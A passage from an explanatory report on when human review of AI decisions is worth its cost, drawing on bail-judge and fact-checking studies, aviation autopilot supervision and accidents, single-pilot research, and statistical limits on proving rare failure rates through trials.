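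Even careful readers make mistakes, which weakens the effect. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of the better information. An insurer therefore shouldn't buy worse software to keep its clerks attentive. It also shouldn't assume that the catch rate from the first months of a trial will hold, because the software will have improved and the clerks will have noticed and may check less carefully. Pilots who supervise autopilots have to stay attentive for years, much longer than it takes to review 44 applications.

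### Good and bad reviewers

An average catch rate can also hide large differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and may override it. The judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missing a court date or committing a new offence).

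Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used differences in whom judges released to estimate misconduct among those who stayed in jail. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient.

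When judges overrode the algorithm, they raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Both groups had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify the better judges by how often they overrode it.

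The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider the relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, and finding ways to constrain the least skilled.

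The insurer could try something similar by measuring s and f for each clerk, although ordinary work provides little evidence about s. At an error rate of 2%, a clerk who reviews 500 claims a month sees only about ten errors. Planting known errors among the claims would speed up the measurement, provided that the insurer removes any missed ones before paying the claims. It could then let its best reviewers override the AI freely and require the others to get a second opinion.

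### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In selective review, the organisation sends a person the cases where the AI is unsure, as in escalation, and also those where a mistake would be expensive. When the AI flags 1,000 doubtful claims a month, as in the earlier example, clerks who review only those catch 42 errors at a cost of $4,000. To catch as many by picking claims at random, they would have to review 6,000 at a cost of $24,000, and they would change about 59 correct decisions to wrong ones instead of 9.

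The insurer could also send its largest claims to a clerk, whatever the AI's stated confidence. Reviewing an unflagged claim pays for itself if an error would cost more than about $1,600.

Now suppose a storm brings in claims of a kind the AI hasn't seen before. It gets 200 of them wrong and is confident about every one, so it flags none. The total stays at 10,000 claims.

| Month | Claims reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Monthly result after paying for review |
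|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 70 | 30 | −$21,900 |
| Ordinary | Flagged only | 42 | 58 | +$11,900 |
| Storm | All | 210 | 90 | +$34,300 |
| Storm | Flagged only | 42 | 258 | +$11,900 |

After the storm, the insurer would do better to review every claim, but the clerks cannot tell because they see as many flagged claims as before and find as many errors in them. The monthly audit of 200 claims could expose the problem if the insurer drew the sample at random from the unflagged claims, because it would then contain about five errors instead of the usual one.

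The fact-checking experiment tested selective review. Agarwal and colleagues showed people the AI's estimate x of the probability that a statement was true, and measured V(x), the share of their answers that were correct. If that estimate is reliable, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is to let the AI decide when this probability is higher than V(x), and otherwise to ask a person. The researchers used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested all five in a second experiment. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people worked best, and showing those people the AI's estimate made almost no difference.

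The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate is based on how people behaved with the older model, and online participants judging general statements are probably less useful than experts with access to a patient or a customer's file. Still, it suggests that selective review may itself be temporary for some tasks.

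*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a way to choose cases for human review that doesn't rely only on the AI's confidence. The method finds groups of cases in which human judgement adds to what an algorithm can predict, and the paper applies it to chest X-rays. This is closer to what an organisation needs to know, because a case that is difficult for the AI may be just as difficult for a person. Hospitals have also tried selective review on real patients, as in a Swedish mammography trial that used an AI's risk score to decide how many radiologists would read each scan.

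### What oversight rules protect

Some laws require human oversight whether or not anyone has measured its effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that such rules presuppose that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much there is to review.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that people generally cannot do what oversight rules ask of them, so the rules help legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight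 works.

The bail results support the part of his argument about ability, since a rule that only guarantees judges the right to override would have protected the 90% who made things worse. Evidence also suggests that an algorithm changes who bears the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may have less to answer for if someone released on an algorithm's advice reoffends.

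Defenders of human oversight reply that accuracy scores leave out much of what people contribute. A person can take account of circumstances that are not in the data, hear an appeal, and answer for the result. The claim about context has some support, since clinical history helped the radiologists and the best judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. But it supports review only by people who have such information and use it well, which most of the judges did not. It is hard to attribute the bail results to other legitimate aims, because the law in that city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

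Accountability does not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits. Public scrutiny had made them more cautious but apparently no better at predicting misconduct. Someone with the power to jail people should arguably still answer to the public, which is a reason to keep a judge even if decisions are somewhat less accurate.

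The right to appeal is the strongest part of the reply, though it doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance. The insurer could let the AI settle claims alone and give any customer who objects a hearing with a clerk who can reverse the decision. The clerk would then spend her time on cases where somebody has new facts to offer. But appeals would mostly come from customers the AI had underpaid, and only from those with the time and confidence to complain. Customers it had overpaid would keep quiet, so the insurer would still have to look for those errors itself.

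## What aviation learned from supervising autopilots

Airline pilots have spent decades supervising machines that are nearly always right, and accident investigators have documented in detail what happens when that supervision fails. An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold a height and heading, or to follow a route the crew has entered into a computer. The autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed. On a typical flight, the pilots take off by hand, engage the autopilot within minutes and disengage it shortly before landing. In between they are on the loop, watching the instruments, talking to air traffic control, steering around storms and deciding what to do if equipment breaks or a passenger falls ill. If the sensors give conflicting readings, the autopilot may switch itself off, and the pilots then have to fly by hand.

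### Automatic landing in steps

Autopilots gained the most authority in fog. An airport's instrument landing system sends out radio beams that mark the runway's centre line and the path down to it. The aircraft follows the beams to a decision height, where the crew must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights. Regulators allow lower limits for better-equipped aircraft and specially trained crews. The table gives typical European limits and the time left before touchdown at a normal descent of about 12 feet a second.

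| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway | Time left at that height |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 metres | 16 seconds |
| II | 100 feet | 300 metres | 8 seconds |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | About 200 metres | Under 8 seconds |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 75 metres | Under 4 seconds |

Each successive category leaves the pilots less time to notice that the aircraft is off course. In the last two, they may see nothing until the wheels are almost on the ground.

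In June 1965, a Trident jet of British European Airways made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. British regulators then cleared the Trident to land in progressively lower visibility: category II in 1968, category IIIA in 1972 and category IIIB in 1975. In the meantime, crews landed automatically in clear weather, when they could take over if the aircraft drifted, and each landing added to the evidence. Getting from the first touchdown to landings in dense fog took about ten years, even though the task was the same every time.

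### The required failure rate and how engineers show it

Pilots landing by hand had a fatal accident about once in a million landings. British regulators wanted automatic landing to be ten times safer, so they required that it cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings.

Today's rule covers every system on a large aircraft. Each failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. American and European regulators derived the number from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided that rate among them.

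A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show such a rate by test flying (the next section deals with the limits of testing for very rare failures). Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an autopilot channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is dangerous only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown. The chance that one channel fails in those 30 seconds is about 8 in a million, far worse than the old limit of one in ten million. Now give the aircraft three channels and let the two that agree outvote the third. The landing goes wrong only if two fail in the same 30 seconds, which has a chance of

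3 × (8.3 in a million)² ≈ 1 in 5 billion

The result depends on the channels failing independently. If 1% of failures hit all three at once, for example because they share a power supply, the chance of disaster is about 400 times higher and only just within the limit. Designers therefore use separate power supplies and wiring, and sometimes different processors and separately written software. An insurer that uses a second AI to check the first has the same problem if both misread the same policy clause.

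Software doesn't wear out, so regulators assign it no failure rate. Instead, they require developers to trace every line of the most critical code to a written requirement and to test every decision in that code. For automatic landing, engineers also simulate a very large number of landings in different winds and compare the results with a smaller number of real ones. The safety case rests mainly on design and analysis, and flight hours are used to confirm it.

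Some aircraft safety calculations also rely on the pilot's response. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Boeing had in effect assumed that pilots would have a high catch rate without measuring it under realistic conditions.

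### Fewer people in the cockpit

In the 1950s, an airliner could carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Forbes BiH article on single-pilot airliners. The radio operator left first, once pilots could speak to controllers directly instead of using Morse code. In the 1960s and 1970s, inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator on ocean routes. The flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, left last, when computers began to manage these systems and show faults to the pilots.

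Removing the flight engineer from the cockpit caused a serious dispute. The main American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted a third crew member on new jets and threatened a national stoppage. In March 1981, President Reagan appointed a task force of three, led by John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The task force had to judge whether the FAA had been right to certify the DC-9-80 for two pilots, and whether two would be enough for the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310.

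ALPA argued that a fault in busy airspace could overload two pilots, and that a third crew member helped to spot other aircraft and gave protection if a pilot fell ill. The task force held hearings, examined workload studies and incident reports, and compared the accident records of jets with two-person and three-person crews. It concluded in July 1981 that two-person crews were no less safe and that safety did not justify a third crew member, and ALPA accepted the result.

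The comparison was imperfect because the two-person jets were smaller and designed differently. But they flew shorter routes, so they spent more of their time taking off and landing, when most accidents happen. That would have made their record look worse per flying hour. The task force also had years of airline service by two-person jets to examine, while no comparable record exists for large airliners with one pilot. Cutting the crew from two to one would remove the colleague in the cockpit who can check the pilot's decisions, a safeguard that remained after the cut from three to two.

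### How supervision decays

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. Supervisors have to notice when the machine fails, although people can't pay attention to a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. They must then take over at a difficult moment, with skills they rarely use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned by doing the job by hand, which later generations won't have.

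An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the loss of attention. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines for faults, some of which it missed. The volunteers noticed about 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. When watching for faults was their only task, they did well even with constant reliability. Complacency therefore seems to come partly from how people decide where to look when they have several tasks.

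The volunteers were not pilots, and an insurer shouldn't expect the same percentages. But in the claims example, with the AI at a 2% error rate, the insurer would earn $15,800 a month at a catch rate of 82% and lose $23,400 a month at 33%.

Supervisors can also misunderstand what the machine is doing even when they are paying attention. An autopilot has many modes, and the same entry can mean different things in different modes. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg and 87 people died. Investigators considered it likely that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but that the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different. An employee could make the same kind of mistake by thinking that an AI agent is only drafting emails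 when it also has permission to send them.

Pilots also worry that they will forget how to fly. To find out which skills fade, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

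In an earlier simulator study, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilots responded well when the emergency came the way they knew from training, but more slowly and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. The insurer that plants errors among its claims to measure its clerks will likewise get too high a catch rate if the clerks know when a test is under way or recognise the typical planted error.

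### The failed handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. This caused the autopilot and autothrottle to disconnect and the flight controls to switch to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

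The engines and wings were working normally. If the crew had left the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have kept flying, and the speed readings would have returned within about a minute. The written procedure for unreliable airspeed was much the same, but neither co-pilot called for it.

Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back, and neither man mentioned the warning. His colleague had told him to descend and had briefly taken control. Each pilot in an Airbus has a separate control stick, and the two sticks don't move together, so it was hard for the colleague to see that the first co-pilot was still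 pulling back.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. At almost the same time, the stall warning stopped, because the aircraft's computers treat speed readings below 60 knots as invalid and the warning doesn't sound without a valid speed. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose a little, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

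France's accident investigation bureau found in its final report (2012) that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The cockpit displays also didn't clearly show that inconsistent speed readings had disconnected the autopilot. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise on similar aircraft without losing control, so the handover did not have to end in disaster. But a safe handover depended on pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height working out an unfamiliar fault within seconds.

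Casner and colleagues' results fit this account, because the co-pilots failed worst at understanding the situation. Extra practice in handling the controls would have addressed only part of the problem. A system that hands a case to a person should also show why it stopped and what still works. Taking over is usually easier for an insurance clerk, who can read the file before deciding. The clerk's position is closer to that of the A330's co-pilots if the AI has been running a process for hours and stops halfway through, with some payments made and others not.

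### Europe's study of flying with one pilot

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have been asking to relax this rule. In 2022, their international association urged ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, to draw up a plan for flights with one pilot at the controls during non-critical periods (Fortune, 2022). Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reported that Airbus was studying the idea for cruise only, with its A350 given extra automatic protection against threats such as fire and engine failure.

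The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), two pilots are on board, but one flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot flies from take-off to landing. Researchers led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR published the results in June 2025 as *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). For the first concept, they reviewed the literature, interviewed industry, ran a large survey of pilots, and carried out experiments in an A320 and an A350 simulator. They went through 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and asked what would change if the second pilot were asleep. For the second concept, they relied on the same work, the literature and the record of small aircraft that already fly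 with one pilot.

Pilots already commonly sleep in turns. One may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then needs 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new concept would extend the time one pilot flies alone to around two and a half hours, while the other rests, possibly outside the cockpit. The researchers found problems in four main areas.

The first was incapacitation, when a pilot becomes too ill or drowsy to fly. In a 1971 simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect all its forms or match a colleague's judgement. Pilots don't touch the controls for long stretches of a cruise, so a system that monitors for unusual inputs might not detect the problem. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would be slower, and cargo flights often have no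 cabin crew.

The companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The figures come from accident data, which may omit charter pilots who fell ill but still landed safely. Even so, they are the clearest evidence of how much a second pilot matters when a pilot is incapacitated.

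Fatigue was the second problem. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying also reported being bored throughout. Their workload was comfortable, which suggests that having too little to do was a bigger problem than having too much.

A pilot who has just been woken may not be ready to help fly right away. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier studies. Most pilots in one experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, particularly if that pilot was the captain. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening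 and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

The last major problem was the loss of cross-checks, because a lone pilot would have to check her own work. One pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake was found only after the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues think machines could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Toilet breaks were a practical obstacle too, since healthy pilots need one about every two hours and a lone pilot could not leave the seat.

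Not every result counted against the idea. Crews responded to an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did without one. But the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

The researchers concluded that they could not show one pilot in cruise to be as safe as two, which is a weaker finding than showing it to be less safe. They had no accident rates to compare, and manufacturers had not given them details of the new equipment. EASA's summary limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. But the agency had required evidence of equal safety before any change, so the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the change.

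The study also found little financial benefit. If limits on working hours stayed the same, an airline would still need both pilots on board, and it would have to pay for new equipment and training. Longer permitted hours might change that, but the study found no sign of such plans. An employer likewise saves little by letting a reviewer rest if it still pays her for that time.

EASA has since turned its rule-making towards a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. These systems must first be proven on ordinary flights with two pilots. This is a form of staged deployment, because the equipment builds up a record while the second pilot is still there to catch its errors. Reduced-crew flights on the A350, once expected by 2026, have not happened. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, quotes ALPA's president as saying that the push had stalled. Writing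 in the union's own magazine, Francis credits the union's campaign as well as the safety evidence, and expects the proposal to return as a remedy for fatigue.

The United States is restoring the second pilot on some small jets. In September 2026, the FAA said it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly heavier Cessna Citation 500 models, which it had certified for two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects about 1,250 aircraft and that the exemption is 40 years old. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of lighter Citations also flown by one pilot. That comparison doesn't measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups flew with a single pilot.

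The FAA's other reason applies more widely. In a review that began in 2024, it found incomplete records, training on unsuitable devices and falsified checks. Of the 14 training providers and others with exemptions under one set of rules, 13 lost them or failed to get them extended because they had broken the conditions or not answered the agency. The FAA had allowed a single pilot on condition that the holders met certain standards, but had not made sure they kept meeting them. An organisation that lets an AI act alone on condition of a monthly audit could have the same problem if nobody checks the audits take place.

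### How far the comparison with AI holds

An autopilot does a few well-defined things, and its maker cannot change certified software without showing the regulator that the new version is safe. A general AI system may answer questions about thousands of subjects, and its developer may replace the model several times a year. Ten years of evidence, as gathered for the Trident, would cover many generations of such a system. Engineers also can't repeat the calculation behind the billion-hour rule, because they have no list of parts and failure rates from which to work out how often a language model will misread an insurance policy. An organisation therefore depends much more on trials and on the people who watch the system afterwards. Aviation regulators are working on the problem too. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate AI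 requirements for different areas of aviation.

Autopilots and language models also fail differently. Many autopilot faults make the redundant channels disagree, which sets off an alarm and disconnects the autopilot, whereas a language model can state a wrong figure as confidently as a right one. Aviation also has good ways to learn from mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report incidents confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, and independent investigators publish the causes of accidents. Companies that use AI have nothing with comparable reach, so two insurers could discover the same fault separately, years apart.

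In other respects, supervising office software is easier. A clerk can set a difficult claim aside, whereas a pilot cannot stop in mid-air. The software also makes more mistakes than an autopilot, which gives the clerk more practice in finding them, but she may still miss many if they are rare. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Clerks could therefore catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes once it gets only one claim in a hundred wrong, long before it is as reliable as an autopilot.

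There is some evidence that doctors' skills can fade too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

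A drop of 6 percentage points is large, but doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI or go without it, so other changes may explain the drop. Patients in the later months may simply have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate in examinations with AI was also lower than before, at 25.3%, which gives some support to that explanation. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, but factors they hadn't measured may have contributed. Three months is also very little time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and looked less actively when it was absent, which would be easier to reverse.

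Whichever explanation is right, an organisation that plans to fall back on its staff should know how well they work without the AI. The insurer could pick 200 claims a month at random and have clerks decide them without seeing the software's answer. If a claim takes ten minutes by hand and a read-through takes two, this would cost about $4,000 a month, a tenth of the cost of reviewing everything. The clerks would stay in practice. The insurer could also compare their monthly results from before and after it reduced the check, and see whether the clerks' judgement was getting worse before it had to rely on them.

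## How much trial evidence is enough

Before the insurer stops checking the AI's decisions, it needs evidence that the AI's errors are rare enough. Suppose its clerks review 250 decisions and find no mistakes. The AI may be nearly perfect, or it may get one claim in a hundred wrong. An AI with that error rate would still handle 250 claims without a mistake about 8% of the time.

### The rule of three

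If an AI fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system handles n cases without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. A system with a higher rate would get through n cases without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n. The probability that it is below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because that also depends on what else is known about the system.

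| Cases in the trial | Upper bound with no failure | Upper bound with one failure | Errors still possible in 10,000 claims after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 1 |

The smallest of these trials is the size that Utah chose for a medical AI, which a later section describes.

When the trial produces failures, the bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that few or fewer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten. After one error in 250 claims, the insurer would need a total of about 395 claims, with no more errors, to get back to a bound of 1.2%. But it should choose the length of the trial beforehand. If it extends the trial to 395 claims only after seeing an error, an AI that gets 1.2% of claims wrong passes about 7.5% of the time instead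 of 5%.

Requiring a trial with no errors also rejects good systems. The insurer's check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.8%, and roughly 170 claims without an error would show that the AI is below it. But an AI with a 1% error rate, which is good enough, would pass that test less than one time in five. A longer trial that allows some errors works much better. If the insurer reviews 3,000 claims and accepts up to 41 errors, an AI at 1% passes about 98% of the time and one at 1.8% less than 5% of the time. This assumes that the reviewers find every error. At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer can gather this evidence about ordinary errors in about nine days.

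### Why rare failures defeat testing

Evidence about rare failures is much more expensive. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the number of miles without a death is

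n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the trial would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for harder questions and for more common events.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
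|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they treated the human rate as known and fixed. But many crashes go unreported, and the human death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

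At the same pace, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but by then the technology would already be in wide use. Developers can also measure crashes and injuries long before they have enough data on deaths. But a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the software's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

Researchers in aviation and computing had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, close to the rate that aviation requires of its critical systems. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

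Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, fixing six faults reduced the chance of failure per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a simple formula for what a clean record is worth. After t₀ hours without a failure, someone who knows nothing else about the system should put its chance of surviving another t hours at

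t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A developer's record helps only a little. If its last five products all met their targets and we know nothing else, similar reasoning gives the next product a 6 in 7 chance of meeting its target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

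Evidence from outside the test can fill part of the gap. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines test results with what assessors already have good reason to believe, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that this could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount if confidence in them is already fairly high. To help earn that confidence, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends separate safety systems that contain no machine learning, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The insurer could use an ordinary program to block every automatic payment above $5,000. This program would be easy to test but wouldn't prevent wrongly refused claims. Strigini warned in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'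 plight* (2025) that expensive analyses often prove wrong when they conclude that accidents are extremely improbable.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing they calculated falls to 1.3 years. Claims software comes closer to this than flight software does, since the AI could process years of old claims over a weekend. But somebody must know the right answer to each claim, and the old files contain the clerks' own mistakes.

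### How a good trial result can mislead

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that this is approximate at best for a self-driving car, because its successive decisions can depend on each other. Suppose the insurer's 1,250 trial claims arrive on 50 types of form, 25 claims on each, and the AI reads a given form either always correctly or always wrongly. A trial with no errors then provides only 50 independent cases, so the AI could still misread about 6% of the forms in use, whereas applying the rule to all 1,250 claims would give a bound of 0.24%.

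An average error rate also does not show how bad the errors are. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions with four failures, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log had recorded only the number of failures, an assessor could not have told how many were missed dangers. They show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such records can make a system look much safer than it is. Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, makes the related point in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that a good overall rate can coexist with concentrated risks, such as a shift of harm from one group of people to another.

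The insurer should therefore calculate a separate bound for its worst errors. Suppose a wrongly refused claim sometimes ends in court and costs $20,000. Even if none of the 1,250 trial claims contains such an error, the AI could still make 24 a month once it decides all 10,000 claims. Those errors would cost $480,000 a month, twelve times as much as reviewing every claim.

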